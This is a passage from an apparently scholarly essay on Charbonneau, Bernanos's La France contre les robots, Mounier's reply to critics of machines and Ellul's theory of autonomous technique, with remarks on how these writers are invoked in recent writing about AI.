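The essay was early, but it had forerunners. *Les promesses oubliées de l'écologie politique* (Jarrige, 2017) reviews the philosopher Serge Audier's argument that political ecology began in the nineteenth century, among progressive thinkers who saw no emancipation without respect for nature. The anarchist geographer Élisée Reclus, who came from the same part of France as Charbonneau, published an essay in 1866 on the feeling for nature in modern societies, in which he worried about the spoiling of coasts and mountains. Bernard-Maugiron says that Charbonneau borrowed the phrase "feeling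 for nature" from Reclus, whereas Morillon says it is not known whether Charbonneau had read Reclus's essay. Reclus wanted city people to return to nature from time to time while keeping all the advantages of civilization, so Charbonneau's demand for a different daily life was more radical. The political scientist Patrick Chastenet, whose book is the subject of *Of roots and fruit* (Vaillant, 2024), puts Reclus, Charbonneau and Ellul in a single anarchist line. It seems more accurate to place Charbonneau's essay in that line than at the head of the whole ecology movement.

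The Directives have a weaker claim than the essay. Ingrand writes that the two friends already saw social justice and climate justice as inseparable in 1935, but the passage he quotes is about poverty, wealth and desire. They wanted to limit consumption because they thought its endless growth was bad for people, regardless of its effect on the environment.

The essay reached very few readers at the time. Charbonneau later said that if he and Ellul had been able to devote themselves to the cause, the ecological movement would have taken root in Bordeaux and not in California. He called the outcome a failure, the usual one for precursors, which is hard to reconcile with Roy's stronger claim. There are some links to later ecological activism. Both men campaigned against the development of the Aquitaine coast in the 1970s, and Bernard-Maugiron lists among their early circle the mathematician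 Claude Chevalley, later a founder of the radical ecological group Survivre et vivre. The same list includes Marcel Boiteux, who went on to run the French state electricity company and became a fervent champion of nuclear power.

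## Bernanos's La France contre les robots and its return in writing about AI

Ten years after Charbonneau wrote his essay on nature, Georges Bernanos made a related complaint in *La France contre les robots* ("France against the Robots"), a short, furious book that reached a much larger public. The robots Bernanos had in mind were looms, bombers and the people who serve them, but the title sounds like a warning about AI, which has probably helped revive interest in the book recently.

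### A book from Brazil

Bernanos sailed for South America in July 1938. He first tried to settle in Paraguay, before Brazilian friends gave him a farm between Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte. In a portrait of Bernanos included in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Simone Weil* (2020), Renaud Garcia describes him riding into the town of Barbacena each morning and afternoon, tying his horse to the front of the Bar Colonial and filling school exercise books with his writing. *La France contre les robots* was the last book he wrote in Brazil.

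The film scholar Nicole Brenez, in a note on the website Sabzian, dates *La France contre les robots* to 5 January 1945. A Dutch-language review, *Bernanos over de teleurgang der Westerse cultuur* (1947), dates it to the end of 1944, so Bernanos seems to have finished it around the New Year. The Free French committee in Brazil published the first edition in Rio in 1946, in 250 numbered copies. Robert Laffont then published the book in Paris, and one library's copy of the 1947 Laffont edition is marked "40th edition". French publishers often counted each batch of copies as a new edition, so this probably indicates brisk sales rather than forty revisions. An anonymous English translation, *Tradition of Freedom*, followed in 1950.

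Some accounts misdate the book. The Dominican friar Illtud Evans (1948), in the obituary *Georges Bernanos*, implies that Bernanos wrote it after going home. Word on Fire's *Georges Bernanos and Pope Leo XIV Against the Robots* (2025) has him write it in 1947, on his return to "the hated Vichy France", a regime that had fallen three years earlier. The date affects how to read the book. In January 1945 the atomic bomb was still a secret and the French were short of coal, so Bernanos, writing in Brazil, was guessing at post-war consumer society rather than reporting on it.

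### What he blamed, if not the machines

The danger, Bernanos writes in *La France contre les robots*, does not lie in machines. If it did, people would have to entertain the absurd dream of smashing them, like the iconoclasts who broke images and flattered themselves that they had destroyed the beliefs as well. Nor does it lie in the number of machines. It lies in the growing number of people who learn from childhood to desire only what machines can give. (The Vatican quoted this sentence in its 2025 note on AI.)

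Bernanos's favourite illustration is speed. He imagines people marvelling at having coffee in Paris, an aperitif in Chandernagore (at the time a French trading post in India) and dinner in San Francisco, and asks: "Go fast? But go where?" A machine can supply speed without supplying a reason for the journey, and someone who has learned to want speed for its own sake has lost all measure in Charbonneau and Ellul's sense.

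Until the eighteenth century, Bernanos writes, the world had known only tools, which extend a human limb. He identifies the first real machine, "the first Robot", as an English machine for weaving cotton from about 1760. (The date fits the spinning jenny better than the power loom, which came in the 1780s.) In his account, society had not foreseen the machine and collapsed under its weight. English workmen and the weavers of Lyon broke the machines, and the assistant teachers at Bernanos's school tried to make the boys laugh at these workers. He clearly disapproved of the mockery, but his remark about the iconoclasts explains why he did not recommend breaking machines.

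Profit drives the process. Bernanos writes that there will always be more to gain from satisfying people's vices than their needs. This is the closest the book comes to an economic mechanism, and it is a fairly good one, which works without anyone intending the result. A man who needs boots stops buying when he has them, so a manufacturer profits more from wants that have no natural end, and more still if customers acquire them young.

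Bernanos is less consistent about intentions elsewhere. *La France contre les robots* (Avarvarei and Dominte, 2019), a law article that borrows his title, quotes him as writing that the "Civilization of Machines" follows no ideological plan, at least directly, and defends only the primacy of action. It also quotes his best-known line, that modern civilization is a universal conspiracy against inner life. If there is no plan, the conspiracy can only be a figure of speech. A charitable reading is that far more people profit from haste and noise than from leaving others in peace.

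Bernanos thought that only inner life puts a man in touch with his soul. He denied that propaganda could empty a man of his soul as a cook guts a rabbit, but he thought a man might well keep his soul and never feel it.

People in this state suit the new order, in Bernanos's view. He writes that "Obedience and irresponsibility" are the two magic words that will open the paradise of the machine civilization. They go together because someone who only obeys need not answer for what follows. He also held that technique now closely united regimes that ideology had once opposed. All the governments at war relied on total mobilization, and he expected them to go on to "total mobilization for total peace". He concluded that a world won for Technique is lost for Freedom, which is the sentence his admirers quote most.

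Charbonneau and Ellul had already made much the same argument about liberalism, fascism and communism, and Bernanos's version has the same weakness. He called the differences between the warring governments' techniques negligible while the Nazi death camps were still holding prisoners. A state that registers its citizens to ration bread may use the same methods as one that registers them for deportation, but the difference between the two is hardly negligible. Bernanos himself acted on that difference by spending the war writing for one side.

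Another argument does not depend on theology. New Oxford Review's *Are We Living in Georges Bernanos's Utilitarian Nightmare?* reports his view that people could undo by hand what they had done by hand, whereas only machines can undo the injustices of a machine-made civilization. A villager can pull up a landlord's fence, but if a faulty program stops the pensions of fifty thousand people, no clerk can restore them by hand. The remedy is another program, so each repair makes people more dependent on machines.

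### Fingerprints and identity papers

Alphonse Bertillon, a Paris police official, began identifying suspects by their body measurements in the 1880s and later added fingerprints to his files. An anonymous English version of Bernanos's book, *France Against the Robots*, gives at length a passage in which someone asks a reluctant citizen what he has to lose by being identified this way, since only a criminal benefits from hiding. The man sees that the argument has force but remains unconvinced.

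Bernanos thinks he was right. Bertillon's procedure threatened only criminals, and strictly speaking it still does, but the word "criminal" has expanded to cover anyone hostile to the regime, the system, the party or the man who embodies them. The citizen who gives his fingerprints is thinking of the current government, but the next one will have the file too. This had just happened in France, where the Vichy government made an identity card compulsory in 1940 and in December 1942 ordered Jews to have the word "Juif" stamped on their papers.

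Bernanos suggests that people come to accept such controls through habit. He recalls the idea that a citizen with no police record may conceal his identity, even just for the pleasure of it, and says that this no longer enters anyone's mind. Leaving the key in the lock for the police may soon seem as natural as opening one's wallet on request does now. He asks why people would hesitate to be branded on the cheek or the buttocks, like cattle, if the state found it more practical.

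With his joke about branding, Bernanos makes the serious point that people judge each new measure against what they already put up with. As a forecast, it has not been very accurate. Many democracies have issued identity cards for generations, and their police still need a reason to enter a home, because courts and voters sometimes refuse what officials ask for. This objection doesn't affect his argument about the word "criminal", which applies equally to a database of faces, since it can be used to identify people without branding them.

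Bernanos also considered how fear would affect liberty. New Oxford Review quotes his prediction of a world in which anyone could hold an entire city at his mercy. He expected that police would make up nine-tenths of the population, and that a citizen crossing the street would have to take off his trousers twice for officers looking for a milligram of the dangerous substance. He does not deny the danger, but asks what people will accept once they fear it. The same reasoning would apply to a government that monitored everyone's use of AI in case somebody built a weapon with it. A critic like Bernanos could therefore believe that AI might lead to catastrophe and still fear the measures taken to prevent it.

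### The airman's clean cuffs

The other example is the airman who bombs a city. In a line that Evans quotes, Bernanos says modern warfare lets a man kill thousands of innocents "without soiling his cuffs or his imagination". A soldier with a bayonet sees a face and has to overcome his own disgust. The airman receives a position on a map, reads his instruments, releases the bombs from several thousand metres and flies home. Other people chose the target, filled the bombs and fuelled the aircraft, and each did a small task correctly. Bernanos's two magic words, obedience and irresponsibility, describe this arrangement well, since the crew follow orders and do not feel responsible for the deaths. Bernanos writes that "a collective group has no conscience", a phrase that R.F.T. (1950) picks out in a review of *Tradition of Freedom*.

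The example is disturbing because the airman need not be cruel. It fits Allied crews as well as German ones. In the summer of 1943 Allied bombers killed more than 30,000 people in Hamburg in little over a week, and most of the men aboard were probably no worse than their neighbours.

What Bernanos saw in Majorca shows the limits of this point, however. The killers there used rifles at close range, so massacre needs neither distance nor advanced machinery. The bomber lets people kill on a larger scale and without seeing their victims, a sight that sometimes stops them.

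### Robots that revolt and robots that obey

The word "robot" was only a quarter of a century old when Bernanos used it. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced it in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). His brother Josef had suggested the name, which comes from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people that a company makes and sells as workers and soldiers. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Čapek et Saint-Exupéry* describes the play as a dystopian comedy in which the robots rise against their engineers, who are suddenly helpless. In this complete takeover scenario, written before there were any computers, the robots go on to kill every human being but one.

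Unlike Čapek, who imagined manufactured beings that gain a will, Bernanos feared that people would give up their own. The first robot in Bernanos is a textile machine, which never acquires aims. The inhabitants of his "Paradise of Robots" are human beings who have stopped taking responsibility for their actions.

Avarvarei and Dominte nevertheless group Bernanos with Čapek as men who deplored the dehumanization of man through technology, and they have some reason to. In *R.U.R.*, human beings have stopped working and even having children before the robots revolt, and they are easy to overthrow partly because they have handed everything over to the robots. Čapek therefore combined the fear that machines will overthrow people with the fear that people will decline by relying on them. People now often treat these fears as rivals, and Bernanos wrote only about the second.

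### A revolution without a programme

Bernanos opens the book by predicting that France's attitude will be revolutionary if tomorrow's world resembles yesterday's. He compares the growing forces to gas under pressure in a cylinder. He has in mind a revolution in the spirit of 1789, when, by his account, all the French were briefly united in one tradition of liberty. He expects the young to lead it, out of a generosity that a materialist society gives them no way to express.

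Bernanos says very little about what the revolutionaries should set up, whereas the Bordeaux Directives had at least proposed small local units and a guaranteed income. He instead describes a type of person, the one enemy the "Technical State" will have. He calls this enemy in turn the man who does not do as everyone else does, the man with time to lose, and the man who believes in something other than Technique. This man is not idle, because Bernanos valued freedom for making service possible, and he understood service as an act of the will towards something one loves.

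It is hard to see why children who learn to want only what machines supply would revolt. Bernanos's passage about the soul offers an answer. Training can cut people off from their souls but cannot remove those souls, so revolt always remains possible. A reader who does not believe in souls can argue that no training is ever complete, which is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology and gives less ground for confidence. Bernanos himself became less hopeful about politics. According to the introduction to *Why We Live in a World of Machines*, from his last essays, he concluded that the same anti-humanist spirit also animated revolutionary politics.

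Bernanos's faith in France is harder to defend. He held that French civilization, as the heir of Greece, had worked for centuries to form people fully responsible for their acts, and that France therefore refused the robots' paradise. But Bertillon was French, and so were the officials who stamped the identity cards. Like Duhamel, Bernanos treated a condition he could see at home as foreign.

Bernanos also insults his readers, calling them imbeciles and dogs and telling them that he is not speaking to them anyway. The word "imbecile" does have some content. R.F.T. quotes him as saying that the fool "is never simple and very rarely ignorant", and *Bernanos over de teleurgang der Westerse cultuur* identifies the fools as intellectual technicians who have submitted to money and power and no longer try to understand. This is a recognisable type, the expert who can improve any procedure and never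 asks what it is for. In the pages on speed, though, Bernanos abuses anyone who would like to reach Marseille sooner, presumably including people with an urgent reason, such as a sick mother. He offers no argument against them and treats anyone who objects as another fool. Mounier did object, in a dispute that Horák (1992) describes in *Emmanuel Mounier a Georges Bernanos*.

### The book's second life

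Jean-Marie Straub's ten-minute film *La France contre les robots* (2020) shows a man walking beside Lake Geneva and reciting Bernanos. The film does not mention AI. In her note for Sabzian, Brenez says the robots are industrial machines that dominate under every political and economic system. She finds three accusations in the text: machines have destroyed the relation between human beings and nature, a civilization of the Number has replaced one of the Word, and the term "progress" now refers to technology instead of morality.

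Garcia's portrait for Pièces et main d'œuvre, also from 2020, uses the same argument. He calls the book "our anti-industrial breviary" and quotes its passages on rival regimes, branding and the Technical State. He goes too far in suggesting that the book contains all of Ellul's trilogy on technique in early form. Bernanos anticipates some of Ellul's conclusions, but he says little about how one technique creates the need for another, and Ellul had been working on the subject with Charbonneau since before the war.

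Avarvarei and Dominte, who teach in Romania, were among the first to connect the book with AI at any length, and they use about half of its argument. They quote Bernanos at length and see that he did not oppose technical progress as such. They also make interesting use of him in copyright law, contrasting an Anglo-Saxon doctrine based on skill and labour with a French one based on the mark of a personality in the work. The difference matters for machine-made texts because a program can replace much of the labour without having a personality to leave a mark.

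Their article then changes subject, turning to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and declares that Bernanos "must have been right" because Elon Musk warns that AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This doesn't follow, because Musk could be right about AI even in a society of thoughtful and independent people, and Bernanos could be right about people even if machines never became intelligent. The article also cites an open letter of July 2015 as a general warning about AI, but the letter was about autonomous weapons, a subject much closer to Bernanos's airman.

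*Bernanos contre les robots* (Nadeau, 2023), a six-page article in the magazine *Inter*, replaces "La France" in Bernanos's title with his name. This is a reasonable correction, since Bernanos, not France, opposed the robots.

Word on Fire, an American Catholic media organisation, published its article in July 2025, two months after the election of Pope Leo XIV, who had named AI as a challenge for the Church. The article begins with two quotations, one of them from Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker with Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore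 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A sentence from Bernanos about the destruction of matter appears below Good's proviso, which makes the two men seem to be warning of the same danger. But Avarvarei and Dominte quote that sentence as part of a passage on the atomic bomb, and they credit it to a 1953 book, not to *La France contre les robots*. The body of the article does use Bernanos's real argument, with long quotations on the machines' "invasion", on speed and on the inner life, but it never returns to Good's proviso.

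Good's proviso reflects a worry about whether the machine would be docile, while Bernanos worried about docile people. The Dutch-language reviewer understood him to mean that this human docility explained the war more than Hitler did. Even if engineers fully met Good's condition, with a machine that stayed under control and did whatever its owners asked, Bernanos would still question where the owners had learned what to ask for.

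## Mounier's reply to the fear of machines

Mounier (1959), in *La petite peur du XXe siècle* ("The Little Fear of the Twentieth Century"), accused Bernanos and other critics of machines of panicking like children. The book, first published in 1948, contains three lectures from 1946 to 1948: one on the fear that the world is ending, one on hostility to machines, and one on Christianity and progress. The book is better than its scolding tone suggests, mainly because Mounier repeatedly concedes more to his opponents than he needs to.

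### Apocalypse and panic

Mounier begins by comparing a passage from the Book of Revelation with a newspaper report of a 1946 atomic test. In Revelation, a burning mountain falls into the sea, killing a third of the creatures in it and destroying a third of the ships. The newspaper describes a column of smoke as high as a mountain, thousands of dead sea creatures and several large ships sunk. Mounier says that, for the first time in a long while, people feel that the world itself could end. He distinguishes this from the end of a civilization, which people usually fail to notice. As an example, he cites a booklet he was given at his wedding that dated the end of the Roman Empire to 395, and remarks that the Romans of that year would have been very surprised to hear it.

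Christians had expected the end of the world at least twice before, in the first generation and around the year 1000. Mounier argues that they were not terrified, because they believed the end would bring God's kingdom, and they prepared for it. Around the year 1000 they founded monasteries, built churches and held assemblies to keep the peace of God among neighbours. They read the Apocalypse as a poem of triumph, whereas modern catastrophism, in his view, expects destruction without that hope. He admits that nearly all historians of his day thought the story of the year 1000 a legend, and he relies on Marc Bloch and a recent Sorbonne thesis against them. If the majority were right, he would lose his best example, but he could still distinguish fear that moves people to work from fear that stops them.

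Mounier calls the modern fear "infantile" and borrows an illustration from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. A traveller who knows nothing about cars throws up his arms when the car breaks down, certain that the day is ruined, until the driver lifts the bonnet and turns a bolt. But Mounier immediately finds this picture too comforting. He says Europeans are more like a passenger who can't drive, in a car going at full speed, whose driver has suddenly died. Their ministers still make speeches and perform ceremonies, but they no longer command anything.

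This second picture considerably weakens the charge that the fear is "infantile", because a passenger beside a dead driver has every reason to be frightened. Neither waving his arms nor being told that his fear is immature will help him.

Mounier writes that before the atomic bomb, any individual could shoot himself, but humanity as a whole was condemned to have a future. Now it can destroy itself, and it will need a heroic effort not to. He says that humanity's maturity begins at this hour, meaning that it has become responsible for its own survival. "Maturity" is a generous word, since people can gain a new power without the maturity to handle it, and Mounier himself says that human wisdom is out of breath trying to catch up. Still, Mounier, the friendliest to machines of these four writers, readily took human extinction seriously.

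Mounier objects to people using the prospect of apocalypse as an excuse for not acting. He writes that Europeans had worn out every other alibi, from the Jesuits and the Freemasons to a shortage of summer rain, and were now turning to this one. In his view, their troubles were many but could be identified, and they lacked the will to deal with them. He is just as hard on people who promise that good sense will prevail, and jokes that he would intern them, very comfortably and with their families, in a region of moderate hills.

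Whether talk of catastrophe works as an alibi depends on who is talking. Mounier quotes Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb. Urey wrote in 1946 that he and all the scientists he knew were frightened, and that he wanted to frighten his readers too. He was then campaigning for international control of atomic energy. He had responded to his fear by working, much like the church builders of the year 1000, though without their hope of heaven.

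### Blaming the machine for its owner

Mounier argued against the critics of machines at a conference of sociologists in Paris in June 1947. He warned his audience that he had no systematic data and more questions than answers.

Mounier distinguished what he called anti-machinism from the actions of workers who smashed machines early in the industrial revolution. Those workers had lost their jobs, or had come under factory rules that let employers take back much of their pay in fines, and they had no theory of machines. The theory came from writers such as Thomas Carlyle, John Ruskin, Gina Lombroso and Bernanos, who used trains, cars and radios with a clear conscience. Mounier called it a bourgeois myth in which the labour movement had played almost no part.

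Mounier argues that these writers believe they are attacking the machine but are mostly attacking the capitalism that first put it to use. He cites Marx, who wrote that workers need time and experience to distinguish the machine from its capitalist use. He then uses Bernanos's own words to support the point. Bernanos had written of making people disgusted with machines, "that is to say" with a life governed entirely by output, efficiency and finally profit, and Mounier underlines "that is to say". If the objection is to profit, another kind of economy could get rid of it and keep the machines.

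The quotation proves less than Mounier wants. Soviet planners cared about output and efficiency as much as Henry Ford did, and Bernanos had said in the same book that the danger does not lie in machines. More seriously, Mounier withdraws the argument before the end of the lecture. He says that Marx had known only the moderate beginnings of the technical frenzy and had no good reason to tie its harms to capitalism alone. The same things had since happened under very different regimes, which suggests that technique has a *hybris*, a tendency to excess, of its own. He recalls that Ford, when asked why he kept adding to his enterprises, answered that he could not stop. Anyone who accepts this can no longer say that the critics have simply blamed the wrong thing.

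Mounier also accuses the critics of mistaking a bad start for a permanent condition. When a car sounds its horn close to him, he jumps and makes some ridiculous gestures before getting out of the way, and he thinks humanity is still at the gesturing stage with machines. He argues that machines that now pack workers into huge plants may later allow small ones. He expects the growth of machinery to slow down by itself, because basic inventions reach a point where nobody can improve them, as he thinks black-ink printing and the telephone already have. He also expects people to have enough conveniences before long and to stop craving more.

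Six months after Mounier spoke, researchers at the American telephone company's Bell Laboratories built the first transistor, and the telephone has since become a pocket computer. One failed example doesn't refute the whole forecast, but this one failed for a reason that applies widely. A telephone is finished only if its sole purpose is to let two people hear each other, and engineers and salesmen found other purposes that customers came to want. Bernanos had predicted this fairly well when he remarked that vices pay better than needs, as had the two friends in Bordeaux when they wrote that comfort has no stopping point. Mounier called it puerile to extrapolate from present trends, but his own forecast of a levelling-off was an extrapolation from two devices.

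Mounier's predictions about soot were more accurate. Critics had treated soot-blackened cities as inherent to industry, but Mounier pointed out that electricity was replacing coal and predicted bright, clean factories. Much of that came true in Western Europe.

Mounier's reply to Ruskin about the telegraph is also hard to answer. Ruskin had asked people who were proud of exchanging telegrams with Bombay what the messages said, and whether they or India were any better for them. Mounier replies that a faster message cannot make anyone good, and that only a fool would blame it for that. The reply also answers part of what Bernanos says about speed, since passengers on a fast train are still free to choose where they are going. But Bernanos also thought that people would come to want speed instead of a destination, and to refute that, Mounier would have needed evidence about how trains affect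 passengers.

### Where the fear comes from

Mounier spends much of his lecture to the sociologists explaining why people dislike machines. He starts with an old contempt for manual work. Cicero thought nothing noble could come from a workshop, and French secondary schools still kept middle-class children away from tools. He adds the memory of war. French musket makers were standardizing parts in 1785, Napoleon III's demand for steel that could withstand new shells led to the Bessemer process, and drill taught soldiers to move like parts of a mechanism. Here he borrows Bernanos's line about the gentleman who kills thousands without dirtying his cuffs, and does not dispute it.

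Beneath both, Mounier finds an image of nature as a warm, unchanging mother whom it would be sacrilege to correct. He suspects that people who defend the landscape are often expressing their attachment to this image. He adds that it was perhaps no accident that Duhamel founded the French school of Ruskin on a visit to a slaughterhouse.

Against this image, Mounier says that human nature is, one could almost say, artifice. It is not natural for people to fly, but they have flown, and they are no less human for it. This refutes the objection that a synthetic material is bad just because it is synthetic. But it cannot show whether a particular invention is good, because if everything people make is natural to them, then so are the factory fines and the atomic bomb, and people still have to judge each on other grounds.

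Tracing the fear of machines to its origins does not show that it is wrong. A man may fear dogs because one bit him as a child, and still be right that the dog in front of him is dangerous. The memory of war is closer to evidence than to prejudice, since the wars took place and machines made them worse. Mounier half concedes this when he says that instinct has sensed a real danger. Someone could also trace his own confidence to a Christian's need to believe that history has a direction, and that would not refute him either.

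The claim that anti-machinism is bourgeois has the same weakness, and it oversimplifies the history. In 1913 Renault workers struck against managers who timed their movements with stopwatches. Mounier could reply that they were fighting an employer's methods, not machinery. But in that case the labour movement opposed technique in Ellul's sense, and only a narrow definition of the subject excludes it from the history.

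Mounier's evidence is weakest when he talks about Africans. He had recently visited Africa, where ethnographers and colonists told him that black Africans were curiously bad at turning movements and at seeing a perpendicular, and that they wrecked any mechanism with astonishing speed but then kept it going brilliantly with bits of string. The colonists were describing people they ruled, without any test or comparison, yet Mounier presented this to a scientific meeting as a general finding. The anecdote is also inconsistent, because anyone who can keep a broken engine running with string must understand what its parts do. Mounier had warned his audience that his material was thin. His claims about the European middle class also rested on little more than impressions, but he at least knew the people he was describing.

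Mounier comes closest to the idea of machines that act when he retells part of *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler's novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. Butler's imaginary author observes that one locomotive can warn another only through the ears of its driver, and asks whether machines might one day signal to each other directly. He argues that machines already reproduce with the help of people, much as plants rely on insects to carry pollen. If machines have as long to evolve as life has had, he adds, people may end up as parasites on them, like aphids. People already depend on machines so much that the human race would die out within six weeks if they all disappeared. Mounier retells this with evident enjoyment, then writes, "But let us leave the myth." He predicts that the robot will be one of the great myths of the century. He does not argue that Butler's machines are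 impossible, and machines have long been able to signal to each other without a human ear in between, which was one of Butler's conditions.

### A machine for forgetting people

Near the end of the same lecture, Mounier turns to a danger he considers real, that people will become things. He says that mechanics leaves out what nobody can measure, industry what it cannot use, and trade what has no price. People who ignore something for long enough forget it, and then deny it exists. A villager knows who his customer is, but the head of Citroën does not. Mounier adds that it is easy to cross a man off a list with a red pencil, even when the list will eventually reach a killer, but difficult to kill him while he is looking at you. He concludes that "the machine for saving humanity" is first of all a machine for forgetting people, and insists that "machine" here includes mechanisms whose cogs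 are people and files.

Ellul could have agreed with most of this. But Mounier thinks the danger comes from everything people put between themselves and the world, not only machines. Law, language, the state and the Church can all make the people who use them rigid, and a Christian can lose himself in his Church as a worker can in his factory. Someone who refused every intermediary would have to live like a mollusc on a rock. This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects everything impersonal, but it applies poorly to the friends in Bordeaux, whose own guaranteed minimum would have needed registers and officials.

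Mounier also thinks that technique contains its own restraint. In his view, resentment can be limitless, as Hitler showed, but a technocrat measures results, and even an unkind one will hesitate to start a war whose losses would outweigh its gains. Hitler is a poor example for this argument, because German engineering and administration served his resentment very efficiently. Calculation restrains people only when they are willing to weigh their aim against the losses it would cause, and a regime can decide to pursue its aim regardless.

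### Progress as a Christian idea

In the lecture on progress, Mounier asks whether Christians have any reason of their own to oppose machines. He argues that most Greek thinkers believed time is cyclical. The Stoic Chrysippus, for example, taught that a man called Dion would one day return in the same body, or nearly the same. Jews and Christians introduced a history with a beginning and an end, in which something can happen once and for all. He concludes that the modern idea of progress descends from Christianity, even though advocates of progress have used the idea against the Church for two centuries.

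From this Mounier concludes that no civilization has an original sin and that there is no "sin of machinism". He sees the machine as an extension of the human body, and he applies St Paul's description of the body as a temple of the Holy Spirit to it as well. People who fear hunger have little attention left for spiritual life, so machinery that frees them from that fear serves a religious purpose. He says technical progress is "never neutral", rejecting the usual compromise that it is a neutral tool, and that it can go so badly wrong because its proper destination is so good. Speaking to the sociologists earlier, he had called the technical side of the telegraph morally neutral, so either he changed his mind or he was describing one component there and technical progress as a whole here.

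Mounier called his attitude "tragic optimism". He believed that history rises in the end, but unevenly, that people living through it can't make out its course, and that catastrophes remain possible until the last day. In *Be Not Afraid*, a review of the English translation, Nicholl rightly admired him for facing evil without despairing. But the optimism rests on the belief that Christ has already saved the world, so it offers no reassurance to a reader who doesn't share that belief. Even a believer can't tell from it whether a particular machine is safe, or whether the next century will be one of history's low points.

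### The quarrel with Bernanos

Mounier and Bernanos had once been on good terms. Horák reports that *Esprit* gave Bernanos much admiring attention before the war, and that from 1946 Bernanos attacked the review for its indulgence towards Marxism. Mounier first criticized *La France contre les robots* in print in *Esprit* in February 1948. Bernanos died that July, leaving little time for an exchange. In the lecture on progress, Mounier is courteous but cutting, doubting that the pamphlet adds much to the affection and gratitude that everyone owes its author.

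Horák says Mounier saw Bernanos's position mainly as an aesthetic reaction against the machine. This understates their dispute, because Mounier ranks aesthetic dislike below the other sources of hostility to machines and quotes Bernanos with approval on bombing and on the inner life. They agreed on much of what machines were doing to people, but Bernanos thought the harm was characteristic of the whole civilization, while Mounier thought it belonged to an early stage.

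Horák thinks Bernanos was one-sided and often unjust, but saw correctly that modern science and technology form a system nobody can stand outside. Horák closes with a remark by Paul Fraisse, who worked with Mounier for many years, that technical progress is nothing to fear so long as its use is transparent and societies can control and steer it. This condition is stricter than anything in the lectures, where Mounier hardly says who would steer technical progress.

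### Two answers from Bordeaux

The claim that the fault lies in how people use machines looks weaker if technique includes the methods of using them, as it does for Ellul. Suppose a government takes over a car factory to run it for human ends. It will need production targets, statistics, a personnel department and a plan for distributing the cars, and it will want the best available methods for each. The factory has a new owner, but its new use also consists of techniques. Mounier had made this objection easier to raise by counting people and files among the cogs.

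Charbonneau's first published book, from 1963, attacked a thinker whom Mounier had praised. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was a Jesuit and palaeontologist who saw human progress as a continuation of evolution. In Mounier's account of Teilhard, life is moving towards both more spontaneity and more organization. Charbonneau called Teilhard the prophet of a totalitarian age. According to Daniel Cérézuelle's short life of Charbonneau, published with Roy's essay, Charbonneau held that economic progress requires people to submit to impersonal discipline, and he called endless growth in both freedom and comfort "a utopia". Someone who gets a car also gets a licence, an insurance policy, a traffic code and a job far enough away to need the car. Mounier would rightly answer that the car also lets its owner visit his sister, but neither man explained how to weigh such benefits against the burdens.

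Charbonneau also had an answer to the charge of clinging to mother nature, in a passage from *Le Jardin de Babylone* (1969) that Roy translates. He writes that people have become aware of nature precisely because it is beaten, and that it remains for human strength "to choose the boundaries that had previously been imposed by our weakness". This is close to Mounier's own idea of maturity, and hardly a child's wish to return to its mother. But Mounier expected machinery to reach its limits largely by itself, as wants were satisfied and inventions finished, while Charbonneau thought that people would have to set them.

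Roy also charges that, through *Esprit*, personalism became the outlook of many of the officials who modernized France after the war, and that progressive Christians used its language to justify giving up the countryside to industrial farming and mass tourism. Mounier, who died in 1950, cannot be held responsible for all of this. But while he gave his readers many reasons to stop fearing machines in general, he gave them very few for rejecting a particular machine.

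## Ellul's argument that technique is autonomous

Ellul thought that modern societies could hardly reject a machine even when they had good reasons to. He argued this in *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, which he finished in 1949 but published only in 1954. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, takes the delay as a sign that publishers had little interest in the subject. French reviewers showed little interest either. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, John Wilkinson, the book's English translator, could find only one review, in the London *Times*.

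The book found its readers in the United States. In March 1962, about two dozen experts met in Santa Barbara, California, to discuss technology, and they argued over an essay in which Ellul, who was absent, summarised his case. Robert Watson-Watt, a Scottish pioneer of radar, blamed Ellul's gloom on his reliance on printed material. Walter Ong, a Jesuit and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Ong had noticed a real difficulty, because a monster wants things, and a reader who learns that technique is "autonomous" may conclude that Ellul thought technique wants things too.

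### The seven characteristics

Ellul formally defines technique as the "totality" of methods, of every kind, that have "absolute efficiency". Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, quotes the definition with its qualification, "for a given stage of development", so "absolute" only means the best anyone can do at the time. "Totality" matters more, because people have always had individual techniques, such as a good way to sharpen a saw, but Ellul's claims are about the whole set of methods, which he thought had joined together in the nineteenth century. He attributed this to accumulated science, a growing population, a stable but adaptable economy, a general will to exploit technical possibilities and, perhaps above all, a society whose old groups and taboos had loosened.

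Ellul listed seven characteristics of technique and passed quickly over the first two, rationality and artificiality, because other writers had covered them. Rationality means replacing habit with explicit procedure. A baker judges dough by feel, while a bread factory uses set weights, temperatures and times that a newcomer can follow. Artificiality means replacing natural surroundings with manufactured ones. Engineers who straighten a river for barges then have to manage its level with locks and pumps.

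Ellul called the third characteristic automatism. Once people can compare the results of two methods, those results largely determine which one they choose. If one operation saves ninety patients in a hundred and another saves seventy, the surgeon still decides, but any competent surgeon would choose the first. The fourth characteristic is self-augmentation. Techniques multiply without an overall plan, because each one makes others possible and thousands of technicians add small improvements. The internal combustion engine led to the car and the aeroplane, which created a demand for better fuels and lighter metals.

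Ellul called technique indivisible, meaning that nobody can keep its good uses and discard the bad ones. He gave the example of the police, who need information about everyone, including people who will never break the law, to catch criminals efficiently. Protecting the public therefore also involves watching it. Bernanos had feared that a later government would misuse the fingerprint file, but Ellul thought the file already put everyone under supervision, even when honest officials used it properly.

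Universality, the sixth characteristic, means that technique spreads to every country and every activity. A factory that opens in a farming region draws people out of their villages and weakens their families and local groups, which recreates the conditions that had favoured industry in Europe. By autonomy, the last characteristic, Ellul meant that technique develops by its own laws, and that economics, politics and morals follow. He argued that industry and the armed forces began to automate simply because it had become possible, and that the economic or political reasons that seemed to explain the decision came afterwards.

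### From a technological society to a technical system

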